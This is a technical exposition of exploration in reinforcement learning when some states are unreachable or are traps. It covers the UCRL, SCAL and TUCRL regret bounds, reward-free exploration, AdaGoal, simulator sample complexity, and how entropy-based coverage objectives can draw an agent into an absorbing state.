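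UCRL works in episodes, and at the start of each one it uses its observations to calculate a range of plausible values for every reward and transition probability. It then picks the MDP with the highest achievable gain among those that fit these ranges, and follows the best policy for that MDP. The episode ends when the agent has doubled the number of times it has taken some action in some state. By then the agent has either collected a lot of reward, because the optimistic guess was right, or gathered data that narrow the ranges and make the same mistake less likely.

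This correction does not work for a state that the agent never enters. UCRL assumes that an unseen state pays the highest possible reward, and that each action leads there with the highest probability the data allow. In the version that Fruit and colleagues analyse, if the agent has tried an action n times without entering the state, this probability is about

(49/3) × ln(2SAt/δ) / n

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the current step and δ is the accepted probability that the ranges are wrong. The value falls as n grows but never reaches zero. And since gain ignores the time it takes to get somewhere, even a tiny chance of entering a state that pays the maximum forever is enough to make a plan look optimal.

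Suppose that the agent in the five-state model knows only that no reward is above 2. Staying in s3 pays 1, but UCRL assumes that U pays 2. While the agent stays in s3, the range for that action narrows, until going around the loop looks like a faster way into U. Each lap then narrows the ranges for "forward", until staying looks better again. The agent keeps switching between the two, and since it loses reward on every lap, its regret is linear. (If the agent knew that no reward was above 1, U would look no better than s3.)

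In a communicating MDP, UCRL's regret starts to grow more slowly than the number of steps after at most about D²ΓSA steps, where D is the diameter and Γ is the largest number of states that a single action can lead to. An unreachable state makes D infinite, so this bound becomes infinite too. Fruit and colleagues note that the problem does not arise when every run has a known, fixed length, because the algorithm then explores only what the agent can reach within that length.

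### Limiting optimism with the bias span

The diameter overstates how much an unreachable state matters. A better measure is the bias span, which is the difference between the highest and lowest bias of any state. A state's bias is the total reward an agent gains or loses by starting there, compared with earning the optimal average from the first step. In the loop, an agent starting in s0 takes three unrewarded steps to reach s3, so s0 has a bias of −3, s3 has a bias of 0, and the span is 3. Adding U, from which the agent would need four unrewarded steps, raises the span to 4, whereas the diameter goes from 3 to infinity.

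Bartlett and Tewari used the span to limit optimism in their REGAL algorithms, but nobody had an efficient way to run them. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2018) provided a practical version called SCAL. The user supplies an upper limit c on the span of the true MDP, and SCAL considers only policies whose bias span is at most c. This rules out plans that depend on a tiny chance of entering a much better state, because an agent that started in that state would skip the long wait to reach it, making the span very large. Up to logarithmic factors, SCAL's regret after N steps is at most proportional to c × √(ΓSAN), even if the diameter is infinite.

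Choosing c is difficult. The guarantee doesn't apply if c is below the true span, and it is weak if c is far above it. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) shows that estimating a tight upper limit on the span from data can take arbitrarily many samples.

One of Bartlett and Tewari's algorithms, REGAL.D, was supposed to work without this knowledge. It guesses how long an episode will last and doubles the guess if the episode runs over. Fruit and colleagues found a sign error in the proof, which replaces an episode's actual length with the guessed length. The guessed length is never smaller, and the term it appears in is subtracted from the regret bound, so the inequality goes the wrong way. They tried to repair the proof and failed.

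Posterior sampling has a similar weakness. It draws an MDP at random from a probability distribution that it updates as data come in, rather than picking the most favourable plausible MDP. The known guarantees for this setting weaken as the largest bias span of any MDP that the distribution allows grows. Fruit and colleagues give an example with two states, one paying 0 and the other 1, in which the agent switches state with probability θ at each step. The span is 1/(2θ), so if the distribution allows values of θ arbitrarily close to zero, the span has no upper limit and the guarantee gives no finite bound. Fruit and colleagues expect most distributions used in practice to have this problem.

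### TUCRL: ruling transitions out and reconsidering them

TUCRL (Truncated Upper-Confidence for Reinforcement Learning), which Fruit and colleagues introduced for non-communicating MDPs, needs no limit on the span. It keeps UCRL's optimism but stops treating a transition as possible if it hasn't appeared after many tries.

At the start of each episode, TUCRL divides the states into those the agent has visited and those it has not. If it ran UCRL on only the visited states, it might never find the other reachable ones. For example, an agent that had visited only s0 and s1 would have no incentive to explore further and find s3.

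TUCRL therefore decides separately for each action in each visited state whether it might lead to an unseen state. Let n be the number of times the agent has tried the action. (The paper subtracts one from this count, with a minimum of 1.) If

n > √(t / (SA))

and the action has never led to an unseen state, TUCRL assumes that it cannot. Otherwise it remains as optimistic as UCRL. The five-state model has S = 5 and A = 2, so after 1,000 steps the threshold is 10 tries, and after 100,000 steps it is 100.

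Because the threshold rises with t, TUCRL never rules out a transition permanently. If the agent rarely takes an action, the threshold eventually exceeds that action's count, and TUCRL again allows for the possibility that the action leads to U. The agent then explores for an episode, until the count is high enough again. An episode also ends as soon as the agent enters a new state.

These checks take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. If S_C is the number of reachable states, the agent spends at most

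2 × (√(S_C × A × N) + S_C × A)

of its first N steps on actions whose counts are below the threshold. With four reachable states and two actions, this comes to 582 of the first 10,000 steps (5.8%) and 5,673 of the first million (0.6%).

TUCRL might still rule out the only route to a reachable state, but Fruit and colleagues show that, after an initial phase, this is very unlikely to leave the algorithm without a way to explore. If TUCRL has ruled out every transition to the unseen states, the agent must have tried every action in every visited state many times. With high probability, the true chance of entering any unseen state is then less than 1/D_C per step, where D_C is the diameter of the reachable part. Getting there would take more than D_C steps on average. But the fastest route to any reachable state takes at most D_C steps on average, so the unseen states must be unreachable.

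With rewards between 0 and 1, TUCRL's regret after N steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

D_C × √(Γ_C × S_C × A × N × ln(SAN/δ)) + D_C² × S³ × A × ln²(SAN/δ)

where Γ_C is the largest number of next states for any action in the reachable part. The first term dominates in the long run and, apart from the logarithm, depends only on the reachable part. The second term covers the initial phase, in which regret may be linear. It includes the total number of states, S, so unreachable states still have a cost. In Taxi, the 100 unreachable states roughly double this term, since (500/400)³ ≈ 1.95.

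### Taxi and a three-state test

Fruit and colleagues compared UCRL, SCAL and TUCRL on Taxi, averaging over 20 runs. With all 500 states in the model, UCRL's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned the task. When they removed the 100 unreachable states, TUCRL did slightly worse than UCRL, which they attribute mostly to TUCRL's wider confidence intervals early on. SCAL did better than TUCRL because they had given it an upper bound on the bias span.

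They also used a three-state model in which one state was unreachable and the agent had a choice in only one state. SCAL's regret appeared to grow logarithmically. TUCRL's grew roughly like √N, with sudden jumps, less and less often, when the algorithm again treated the unreachable state as possibly reachable. In a variant where the third state was reachable but hard to get to and not worth visiting, TUCRL had less regret than UCRL because it stopped trying to reach that state sooner.

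In all these experiments, the researchers shrank the confidence ranges well below the width the proofs require, to 1% of their normal width in Taxi and 5% in the three-state model. The results therefore show that the idea works but do not test the guarantee.

Long stretches of poor play also occur when every state is reachable. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, trace them to the rule that ends an episode when a visit count doubles. The larger the counts, the longer the agent may have to follow a bad policy before it can switch. They propose ending episodes after progressively smaller relative increases in the counts. Under this rule, regret measured from the moment the agent begins to explore grows logarithmically, rather than linearly, with the number of steps. Their analysis assumes a communicating MDP, so it does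 not show whether the rule would help TUCRL when some states are unreachable.

### Why a learner cannot rule out a state cheaply

TUCRL's regret grows like √N because the algorithm never stops checking whether a seemingly unreachable state can be reached. A learner that checked less often would have less regret if the state was unreachable, but it might miss a valuable state that was reachable. Fruit and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this trade-off without prior knowledge.

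Their proof uses a family of MDPs with two states, x and y. The agent starts in x, where the action "stay" gives a reward of 1/2 and keeps it in x. The other action, "try", gives no reward and leads to y with probability ε. In y, the agent can get a reward of 1 per step. The agent knows all of this except the value of ε. If ε is above zero, the best policy is to keep trying until it reaches y, and the optimal gain is 1. If ε is zero, y is unreachable, and the best policy is to stay in x for a gain of 1/2.

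Ideally, a learner would have two properties:

- If ε is above zero, the learner should not need too long to do well. Its expected regret should fall below N/6 after a number of steps that is at most polynomial in 1/ε.
- If ε is zero, its expected regret should grow no faster than a power of log N.

By the lemma, no learner has both properties, even if it knows N in advance. Until the agent reaches y, each try leaves it in x with no reward, whatever the value of ε. So k, the number of failed tries it will make in N steps, cannot depend on ε. If ε is zero, each try adds 1/2 to the regret, for a total of k/2, so the second property requires k to be at most a power of log N.

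Now suppose ε is actually 1/k. The chance that all k tries fail is (1 − 1/k)^k, which is more than 1/3 once k is at least 10. If they all fail, the agent never reaches y and loses at least N/2, so its expected regret is at least N/6. Because k grows so slowly with N, this happens at a value of N larger than any polynomial in k = 1/ε, which contradicts the first property.

For example, take N = 1,000,000 and a learner that makes 10 × ln N ≈ 138 tries. If y is unreachable, the learner loses only 69. But if ε = 1/138, it has a 37% chance of never reaching y, and its expected regret is more than 180,000. A learner that makes up to √N = 1,000 tries would lose 500 if y were unreachable, but if ε = 1/138, it would have only about a 0.07% chance of missing y.

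UCRL and TUCRL have the first property, and SCAL has the second. For positive values of ε, SCAL does well only if ε is at least 1/c, where c is the user-supplied limit on the span. Fruit and colleagues argue that a learner should prioritize the first property, because without it the agent may do badly for an impractically long time. By this standard, TUCRL's √N growth is unavoidable when the agent doesn't know which states are reachable.

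### The assumption that the agent can return

TUCRL's guarantee requires that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Fruit and colleagues point out that this is common in practice, because any task with resets, including Taxi, Mountain Car and the Atari games, satisfies it. They say their results extend to multichain MDPs, but this assumption limits the extension to cases where the agent cannot reach any other region.

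The full six-state example violates the assumption, because the agent can get from s0 to T but not back. Until the agent enters T, TUCRL cannot distinguish T from U. The algorithm treats both as if they give the highest possible reward and as if "side" in s0 might lead to either. Nothing in it discourages the agent from trying "side", and if the agent does so once, it is stuck in T and its regret grows linearly from then on.

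The assumption also excludes some harmless cases, such as the robot that starts in a packing crate and cannot return to it. Fruit and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

### Later regret bounds for weakly communicating MDPs

For weakly communicating MDPs, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(H × S × A × N), where H is the bias span. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) later presented PMEVI-DT, the first practical algorithm to match this rate up to logarithmic factors. It estimates the biases from the data and uses these estimates to limit its optimism, so it does not need the span as an input.

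However, PMEVI-DT's bound reaches the optimal rate only after an enormous number of steps. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) greatly reduces this number with an algorithm called FOCUS. The last column of the table gives the formulas' values for the five-state model, with H = 4, S = 5 and A = 2, leaving out constants and logarithms.

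| Algorithm | Must know the span? | Steps before the bound is optimal | Five-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMEVI-DT | No | H^10 × S^40 × A^20 | 10^40 |
| FOCUS | No | H² × S³ × A | 4,000 |
| FOCUS | Yes | H × S³ × A | 1,000 |

These figures describe the bounds, and PMEVI-DT may do well much sooner in practice. Zamir and colleagues also prove that some of the difference between the last two rows is unavoidable. A regret bound has a main term, which grows like √N, and a second term for the regret from early learning. The second term can be proportional to H if the learner knows the span, but otherwise it must grow essentially like H².

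Knowing the span helps even more if the transitions are deterministic, as in the five-state model, because FOCUS's regret is then almost independent of N. If the span is unknown and the diameter is infinite, the bound still contains a term that grows like √N, which is consistent with the lemma of Fruit and colleagues.

These bounds also hold for an agent that starts in s0 if U leads only to itself. The model is then multichain, but the agent's regret is the same.

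Reachability matters less if the learner has a simulator that it can start from any state. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) shows that about S × A × H / x² simulated steps are then enough to find a policy whose gain is within x of the optimum in a weakly communicating MDP. The learner can test U directly instead of searching for a way in, but unreachable states still increase S and therefore the number of steps.

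Progress has been slower for problems with constraints, in which the agent must also keep the long-run average of a second quantity, such as a measure of safety, above a threshold. For weakly communicating MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Yu and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and total constraint violation both grow roughly like N^(2/3), compared with the previous best of N^(3/4). Their proof relies on a policy that eventually settles into the same region from every starting state. A multichain MDP may have no such policy, so it is unclear whether the method extends to that case.

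## Counting only reachable states, and what resets change

If a coverage score compares the visits to each state with the most that any policy could achieve, unreachable states don't lower it, because they require no visits. TUCRL identifies which states are reachable while it collects reward, but several other methods make reachability part of the definition of good exploration. Most of them assume that something returns the agent to its starting state, and this reset also protects the agent from traps.

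### Exploring before the reward is known

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, divide learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of H-step episodes without receiving any reward. In the planning phase, it is given a reward function and must find a near-optimal policy using only the data it collected. That data must be good enough for any reward function. This suits designers who adjust a reward by trial and error and do not want to collect new data after every change.

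To leave out states that the agent cannot get to, Jin and colleagues call a state s δ-significant at step h if

max over policies π of P_h^π(s) ≥ δ

where P_h^π(s) is the probability that an agent following π is in s at step h. In the six-state example this probability is 0 for U under every policy, so U is not significant for any positive δ.

The coverage condition applies only to significant states. Let μ_h(s, a) be the probability that an exploration episode includes action a in state s at step h. For every δ-significant combination of s and h, the data must satisfy

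max over actions a and policies π of P_h^π(s, a) / μ_h(s, a) ≤ 2SAH

The agent must therefore try each action in s at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as the policy that tries that action there most often. If the agent can reach one state in every episode but another in at most 1% of episodes, the second state needs only a hundredth as many visits.

The factor 2SAH follows from how the algorithm explores. For each target, a combination of a state and a step, it trains policies with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step. It changes these policies so that they choose a random action when they reach their target, and puts them all into one pool. Each exploration episode follows a policy drawn at random from the pool. On average, the agent draws a policy trained for a given target once in SH episodes, and that policy picks a given action once in every A visits to the target. The remaining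 factor of 2 allows for policies that reach their target only half as often as the best possible policy.

### Why rare states cost little

Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²), where ε is the loss of reward they are willing to accept. At each of the H steps there are at most S insignificant states, and any policy is in each of them with probability below δ. With rewards between 0 and 1, whatever happens after the agent enters such a state is worth at most H. Together, the insignificant states can therefore change a policy's value by at most

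S × H × δ × H = ε/2

Their example has five states. The agent starts in s0 and moves to another state, but no action leads to s4, and even the best policy for reaching s2 gets there with probability one in a million. With episodes of ten steps and ε = 0.01, the formula gives δ = 10^(−5), so s2 and s4 are insignificant, while s1 and s3 are significant. An agent that has learned nothing about s2 loses at most 10 × 10^(−6) = 0.00001 per episode.

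This argument depends on the fixed horizon H, which limits the loss from one rare event. If an agent never restarts and keeps taking an action that has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a trap, it has a 63% chance of being in the trap after a million tries.

### The price of preparing for any reward

The algorithm of Jin and colleagues needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes when ε is small. If the agent knows the reward from the start, about H²SA/ε² episodes are enough. Jin and colleagues prove that the extra factor of S is unavoidable. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent has to prepare for all S states because a later reward might make any of them important.

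A policy that exactly maximizes the entropy of its visits covers the states about as well. But Hazan and colleagues' algorithm only approximates this policy, and Jin and colleagues calculate that the number of samples needed for a good enough approximation would grow as S⁵.

Later work settled how the amount of exploration needed depends on H. Ménard and colleagues reduced the upper bound to H³S²A/ε² in 2021, and *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors. In the proof, the agent can wait in its starting state, and the transition probabilities depend on when it leaves, so it has to learn a separate set of probabilities for each of about H departure times.

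If the later reward comes from a limited set fixed in advance, one factor of S disappears and the sample complexity is about H³SA/ε². An earlier algorithm achieved this only for very small ε, because its bound has a second term of H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε. Ridel and Cohen reduce this term to H⁴S²A/ε. With six states, two actions and ten steps, the new term is 28,800 times smaller.

The improvement comes from training for all targets in a single run. At each step h, the agent receives a temporary reward of 1/(c + N) for taking action a in state s, where N counts how often it has already done so at that step and c is a constant. The reward is higher for rarely visited states but never exceeds 1/c, even for an unreachable state, whereas the temporary reward for such a state keeps growing in the algorithm of Gu and colleagues.

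Ridel and Cohen call a combination of state, action and step significant if the exploration policy visits it with probability above a threshold ω. Under this definition alone, a policy that explores little could leave most states out of the significant set. They therefore also prove that the probabilities of visiting the remaining combinations add up to very little under any policy the agent follows later.

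The same approach works when there are too many states to list. *Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2023) constructs a "policy cover", a small set of policies that visits nearly every state in proportion to the highest probability with which any policy can reach it. The agent also acts in separate episodes.

### Exploring everything within L steps

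A designer can also limit exploration by distance. In *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022) ask an agent to learn to reach every state that it can reach from s0 in at most L steps on average. The agent does not know in advance which states these are. It must return a list that includes all of them and no state further away than L + ε, with a policy for each that takes at most ε more steps on average than the fastest policy.

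For each state, the AdaGoal algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of the distance from s0 and an upper limit on that estimate's error. It repeatedly picks the state with the largest error limit among those whose estimated distance is at most L. The agent tries to reach this state for a fixed number of steps and then resets. As attempts to reach a distant or unreachable state fail, its estimated distance rises above L and the algorithm stops choosing it. The search ends when no remaining state has an error limit above ε.

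For small ε, this takes about L³SA/ε² steps, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. In a test on a 52-state grid, the agent had only a one in a thousand chance of getting from its starting state into a second room. AdaGoal learned to ignore that room and concentrated on the far edges of the first one.

The guarantee requires a reset action that takes the agent from any state to s0 with certainty. Tarbouriech and colleagues include it because an agent might otherwise get stuck, but they show that it matters even when the agent can always get back. Their proof uses an MDP with five states:

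- From the start, every action leads to a junction with a tiny probability η, and otherwise to a waiting state from which the agent soon reaches the goal.
- At the junction, one action leads straight to the goal, but the agent does not know which. All the others lead to a slow state, from which it takes 2/η steps on average to reach the goal.

A policy that chooses a wrong action at the junction adds η × 2/η = 2 steps to the average journey, which is more than the permitted error (ε is at most 1). The agent therefore has to find the right action, which it can only do at the junction. If η is one in a million, the agent has at least a 90% chance of not having seen the junction after 100,000 steps. The number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the diameter, which is proportional to 1/η and can be exponentially larger than L, S, A and 1/ε.

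With a reset action, the agent can leave the slow state in one step and try again. A wrong choice at the junction then adds only about η × L steps to the average journey, so the agent can ignore the junction.

AdaGoal's ability to avoid unreachable goals may not carry over to neural networks. The version for neural networks drops the limit on distance and picks goals for which several networks' estimates differ. In tests with a simulated robot arm, it learned faster than uniform goal selection, even when many of the training goals were out of reach. But Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, found that this version kept choosing unreachable goals throughout training in two grid worlds.

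SUN scores each goal by multiplying the goal's novelty by a measure of how quickly the agent can reach it from the agent's current state. An unreachable goal has a true score of zero, however novel it is. The agent has to estimate the scores, so it still chose some unreachable goals, but about one-eighth as often as an agent guided by novelty alone.

### Why a trap still counts as a state to visit

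In Jin and colleagues' five-state example, every state except s0 is absorbing, so the agent makes one move and then stays where it is until the episode ends. But s1 and s3 are both significant, so the coverage condition requires the agent to visit each of them repeatedly. It can do this only because each episode starts again in s0.

The same happens with T in the six-state example. The table applies both measures of reachability, counting s0 as the state at step 1.

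| State | First step at which it is significant | Distance from s0 | Optimal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| s2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| s3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| T | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| U | never | infinite | 1 |

Both measures exclude U, but neither distinguishes T from s1. T is easier to reach than s3, where the reward is. In ten-step episodes, Jin and colleagues' algorithm trains policies for 6 × 10 = 60 combinations of state and step, and nine of these are T at steps 2 to 10. About 15% of its exploration episodes therefore follow a policy trained to be in T.

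The agent has a good reason to visit T in this setting. Until it knows the reward function, T is only an absorbing state, and the reward function might later favor being there. An agent that had never tried "side" in s0 would then miss the best policy. With the original rewards, the best policy earns 7 in a ten-step episode, so the agent loses at most 7 by spending an episode in T. Without restarts, the first visit would lose the agent all the reward it could have earned afterwards, and it would collect no more data about any other state.

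Recent benchmarks also treat traps as places to cover. One of Yang and colleagues' grid worlds has a room that the agent cannot leave until the episode ends, and they criticize competing methods for visiting this room unevenly. Once the agent is in the room, every goal outside it has a true SUN score of zero, so the agent explores the room. This is sensible if the episode will end soon, but nothing in the score discourages the agent from entering.

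### What a simulator changes

A simulator that can start from any state removes the need to return at all. The learner names a state and an action, and the simulator draws a next state. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate what it costs to do without one. Their agent has no resets and has to travel to every state it wants to sample. To collect n samples in a communicating MDP with diameter D, it needs about

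n × D + D^(3/2) × S² × A

steps, and in the worst case no algorithm can avoid the term n × D. If the MDP is not communicating, collecting the samples can take forever. Simulators of this kind may be available for computer games and simulated robots, but not for environments in general.

With a simulator, the learner can examine a trap without being caught in it. But the trap still increases the number of samples the learner needs, because it has to find out which actions eventually lead there. Zurek and Chen account for this with a transient time parameter, B. An agent that follows a fixed policy in a finite MDP eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps returning to. B is an upper bound on the expected number of steps before the agent first enters such a set, from any starting state and under any deterministic policy.

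They illustrate the need for B with three states. In state 1, the agent chooses between two actions. Action 2 leads to state 2, which gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 per step for a while, but eventually leads to state 3, where the reward is 0 forever. Suppose this takes 1,000 steps on average, so B = 1,000. Action 2 is optimal in the long run, but until the learner has seen action 1 lead to state 3, it cannot rule out that action 1 gives a reward of 1 forever. After 100 simulated tries of action 1, there is a 90% chance that it has not seen this happen. After about 3,000 tries, the chance falls to 5%. An agent acting in the real environment could discover this only by ending up in state 3.

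The bias span, which determines the number of samples for weakly communicating MDPs, does not detect this difficulty. In the three-state example it is 0, however long action 1 takes to lead to state 3. For MDPs in general, including those with traps, Zurek and Chen prove that about

S × A × (B + bias span) / ε²

simulated steps are enough to find a policy whose gain is within ε of the optimum from every state. They also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

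In the six-state example, B and the bias span are both 4. The longest journey under the optimal policy takes four steps, from U to s3. The formula gives 96/ε², compared with 40/ε² for the weakly communicating model without T. If the learner knows that the transitions are deterministic, it needs only 12 simulated steps, one for each action in each state.

Zurek and Chen's algorithm converts the problem into a discounted one and needs upper bounds on B and the bias span to choose the discount factor. In the three-state example, action 1 remains optimal in the discounted problem until γ exceeds about 0.999. Choosing γ therefore requires knowing in advance roughly how long a policy can take to settle, including how long it can seem to do well before it ends up in a trap.

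*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) also uses a simulator and treats the two kinds of state separately. For states that the agent keeps returning to under the current policy, its algorithm estimates ordinary action values. For states that the agent eventually leaves for good, it estimates the expected gain after each action, since an action there can determine where the agent ends up.

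B also appears in problems where a second long-run average must meet a threshold. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) shows that the learner again needs about S × A × (B + bias span) / ε² samples if the policy may miss the threshold by ε. Here the bias span is the largest for any deterministic policy, and the result assumes a limit on how much the policies' discounted values vary. If the policy may not miss the threshold at all, the number of samples grows by a factor of 1/ζ², where ζ is the margin by which some policy can exceed the threshold. With a margin of 0.1, the learner needs about 100 times as many.

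## What a trap does to an agent scored on exploration

Without resets or a simulator, an agent can enter a trap only once. An agent that acts at random will eventually enter the trap if it keeps coming within reach of it. An agent that maximizes a coverage score may enter it deliberately, because the trap is one more state to visit.

### How long a random agent lasts

In the six-state example, an agent that starts in s0 and chooses at random has a 1/8 chance of going forward three times in a row and reaching s3 before T. If it reaches s3, it will eventually go forward to s0 and face the same three choices again, with the same risk of ending up in T.

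Let t0, t1, t2 and t3 be the average number of steps before the agent enters T from each state. Then

t0 = 1 + t1/2

t1 = 1 + t2/2

t2 = 1 + t3/2

t3 = 1 + t3/2 + t0/2

The last equation gives t3 = 2 + t0. Substituting this into the others gives t0 = 2 + t0/8, so t0 = 16/7, or about 2.3 steps.

LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives a general method for calculating the average number of visits to each non-absorbing state before absorption. These averages are the entries of (I − Q)^(−1), where Q is the matrix of transition probabilities among the non-absorbing states. A random agent that starts in s0 makes an average of 8/7 visits to s0 (counting the start), 4/7 to s1, and 2/7 each to s2 and s3, for a total of 16/7. It earns a reward of 1 on half of its visits to s3, so its expected total reward is 1/7, however long it runs. Its gain is 0, compared with an optimal gain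 of 1.

The chapter also proves that if the agent can reach an absorbing state from every state, it ends up in one with probability 1. If the chance of avoiding absorption for the next m steps is at most q < 1 from every state, the chance of avoiding it for k × m steps is at most q^k, which tends to 0 as k grows. In the example, s3 is the safest starting point, and the agent avoids T for two steps from there with probability 3/4. The chance of avoiding T for ten steps is therefore at most (3/4)^5, or about 24%. The actual chance from s0 is 1.4%.

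If the chance of entering a trap is the same at every step, p, the agent is still free after t steps with probability

(1 − p)^t

If the agent has a fixed probability p above zero of being trapped at each step, its chance of still being free tends to 0 as the number of steps grows. With p = 0.1%, that chance is 90% after 105 steps, 37% after 1,000 and only about 0.005% after 10,000.

Exploring less often delays entry into the trap but doesn't prevent it. Suppose an agent already knows the best policy for the six-state example but takes a random action with probability ε. It enters T after about 140 steps on average with ε = 0.1, and after about 13,400 with ε = 0.01. Its gain is 0 in both cases. Cutting ε tenfold makes entry take about a hundred times as long because an agent in s3 has to make two wrong choices to reach T, one to leave s3 and another on the way back.

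An agent that explores less and less over time has a chance of never entering the trap, but only if it reduces exploration fast enough. If its chances of entering the trap on successive steps are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that it has avoided the trap after t steps is 1/(t + 1), which tends to 0. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it has a 1/2 chance of avoiding the trap forever. In general, the agent can have a chance of avoiding the trap forever only if the sum of these probabilities is finite. The sum is infinite under the c/n schedule that Singh and colleagues analyse, so the agent tries every action infinitely often in a communicating MDP and is certain to enter T in the six-state example.

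### Why a coverage score can favour the trap

A coverage objective can make an agent enter T on purpose. The table shows four possible runs in the six-state example and the entropy of the visits in each. Each run has eight recorded states, including the start.

| Recorded states | Entropy | Where the agent ends up |
|---|---|---|
| s0, s1, s2, s3, s0, s1, s2, s3 | ln 4 ≈ 1.386 | Free |
| s0, s1, s2, s3, s0, s1, s2, T | 1.560 | In the trap |
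| s0, s1, s2, s3, s0, T, T, T | 1.494 | In the trap |
| s0, s1, s2, s3, s3, s3, s3, s3 | 1.074 | Free |

The second run visits three states twice and two states once, so its entropy is 3 × (1/4) × ln 4 + 2 × (1/8) × ln 8 ≈ 1.560. No run of eight states scores higher, because the agent can reach only five states and cannot divide eight visits among them more evenly. The third run scores better than two laps of the loop, even though its last three recorded states are all T. The fourth run collects the most reward and has the lowest entropy.

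Entropy rises especially fast when an agent makes its first visits to a state. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, who study how to keep entropy low, calculate the effect of moving a small share x of the visits from state a to a state that had none. If a's share was d(a), the entropy increases by at least

x × ln(d(a)/x)

The increase per unit of time moved is at least ln(d(a)/x), which grows without limit as x shrinks. The second run in the table differs from the first only by visiting T once in place of one visit to s3. For this change, the formula gives a minimum increase of 0.087, and the actual increase is 0.173.

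This holds for any state the agent has neglected, whatever happens there. A trap differs in that the agent cannot leave it, but the agent can still keep the trap's share of the record small by entering near the end.

### How the horizon and the discount change the result

The best time to enter T therefore depends on how the score counts time. With a finite horizon, an agent can get close to the highest possible entropy by going around the loop for about four-fifths of the run and spending the last fifth in T. If 100 states count, an agent that spends the last 21 in T can come within 0.001 of ln 5, the maximum for five states. Nothing after the horizon affects the score, but an agent that keeps running will collect no more reward.

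Discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, a policy that goes around the loop and enters T on its 15th step has a discounted entropy of 1.599, compared with 1.379 for a policy that always goes forward. Under the first policy, T accounts for about a fifth of the discounted time, although the agent stays there forever. As γ approaches 1, the best time for such a policy to enter T is after about 1.6/(1 − γ) steps, which is 160 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,600 for γ = 0.999. Raising γ delays the agent's entry into the trap but does not prevent it.

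The long-run score removes this incentive. If the agent is certain to enter T, its long-run share of time there is 1 however late it enters, so its entropy is 0. Always going forward scores ln 4. This supports the argument against discounting in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, although that paper's assumptions exclude traps.

But T scores 0 only because the agent stops moving there. The best policy for reward, settling in s3, also scores 0. If T were instead a loop of five unrewarded states with no way out, an agent could score ln 5 by entering it, more than the ln 4 available outside. The trap would then have the higher long-run score because it contains more states.

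The result also depends on whether one averages the visits over many runs and then calculates the entropy, or calculates the entropy of each run and then averages. The second value is never larger than the first. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) draw this distinction in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. If it picks a room at random each time it is in the middle, it covers both rooms evenly on average, but in some runs it explores the same room twice.

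Suppose an agent goes to T on its first step with probability 1/5 and otherwise goes around the loop forever. Averaged over many runs, it spends a fifth of its time in each of the five reachable states, so the long-run entropy of its average visits is ln 5. Within a single run, the entropy is ln 4 with probability 4/5 and 0 with probability 1/5, for an average of 1.109. Averaging visits across runs before computing the entropy makes this policy look better than always going forward, even though one run in five gets stuck in T. The algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, which picks one policy from a mixture at the start of each run, can behave this way.

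A drawback of scoring single runs is that the best policy may need memory and can be hard to find. To be sure of 1.560 over eight records, the agent must visit both s3 and T, so it has to go to the side from a state where it earlier went forward. Its choice there must depend on the time or on where it has been. Mutti and colleagues prove that policies with a memory of the whole run are always good enough for the single-run score, while policies that use only the current state and the time can fall short. They also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so an efficient method for the general case is unlikely to exist.

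### Rewarding information or control instead of coverage

A designer can also reward an agent for learning about its environment. This reward is also intrinsic, meaning that it comes from the agent's own experience instead of from a task. In *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration*, Loxley (2025) looks for policies that let an agent learn as much as possible about the transition probabilities in a limited number of steps. Under the best policies, the agent also enters absorbing states on purpose, but late.

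In a 4 × 4 grid with an absorbing state in one corner, an agent following Loxley's policy avoids the corner for 185 of 200 steps, then enters it and stays for the last 14. This spreads its samples almost evenly, with about three for each transition probability inside and outside the corner. In a maze with three absorbing states, the agent enters one on step 384 of 400, so it never learns what the actions do in the other two.

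An agent that always takes the action expected to give the most information at the current step does much worse. In an example with two states and 20 steps, it enters the absorbing state on its first or second step, whereas the best policy enters on the seventh. Random actions also lead the agent there too early. Loxley's policies avoid this by blocking the actions that lead to absorbing states until a certain time. The method finds those actions and that time by simulating many runs, and it starts with some knowledge, such as that the grid has one absorbing state in a corner. An agent with only one run could not use this method to learn which actions to block.

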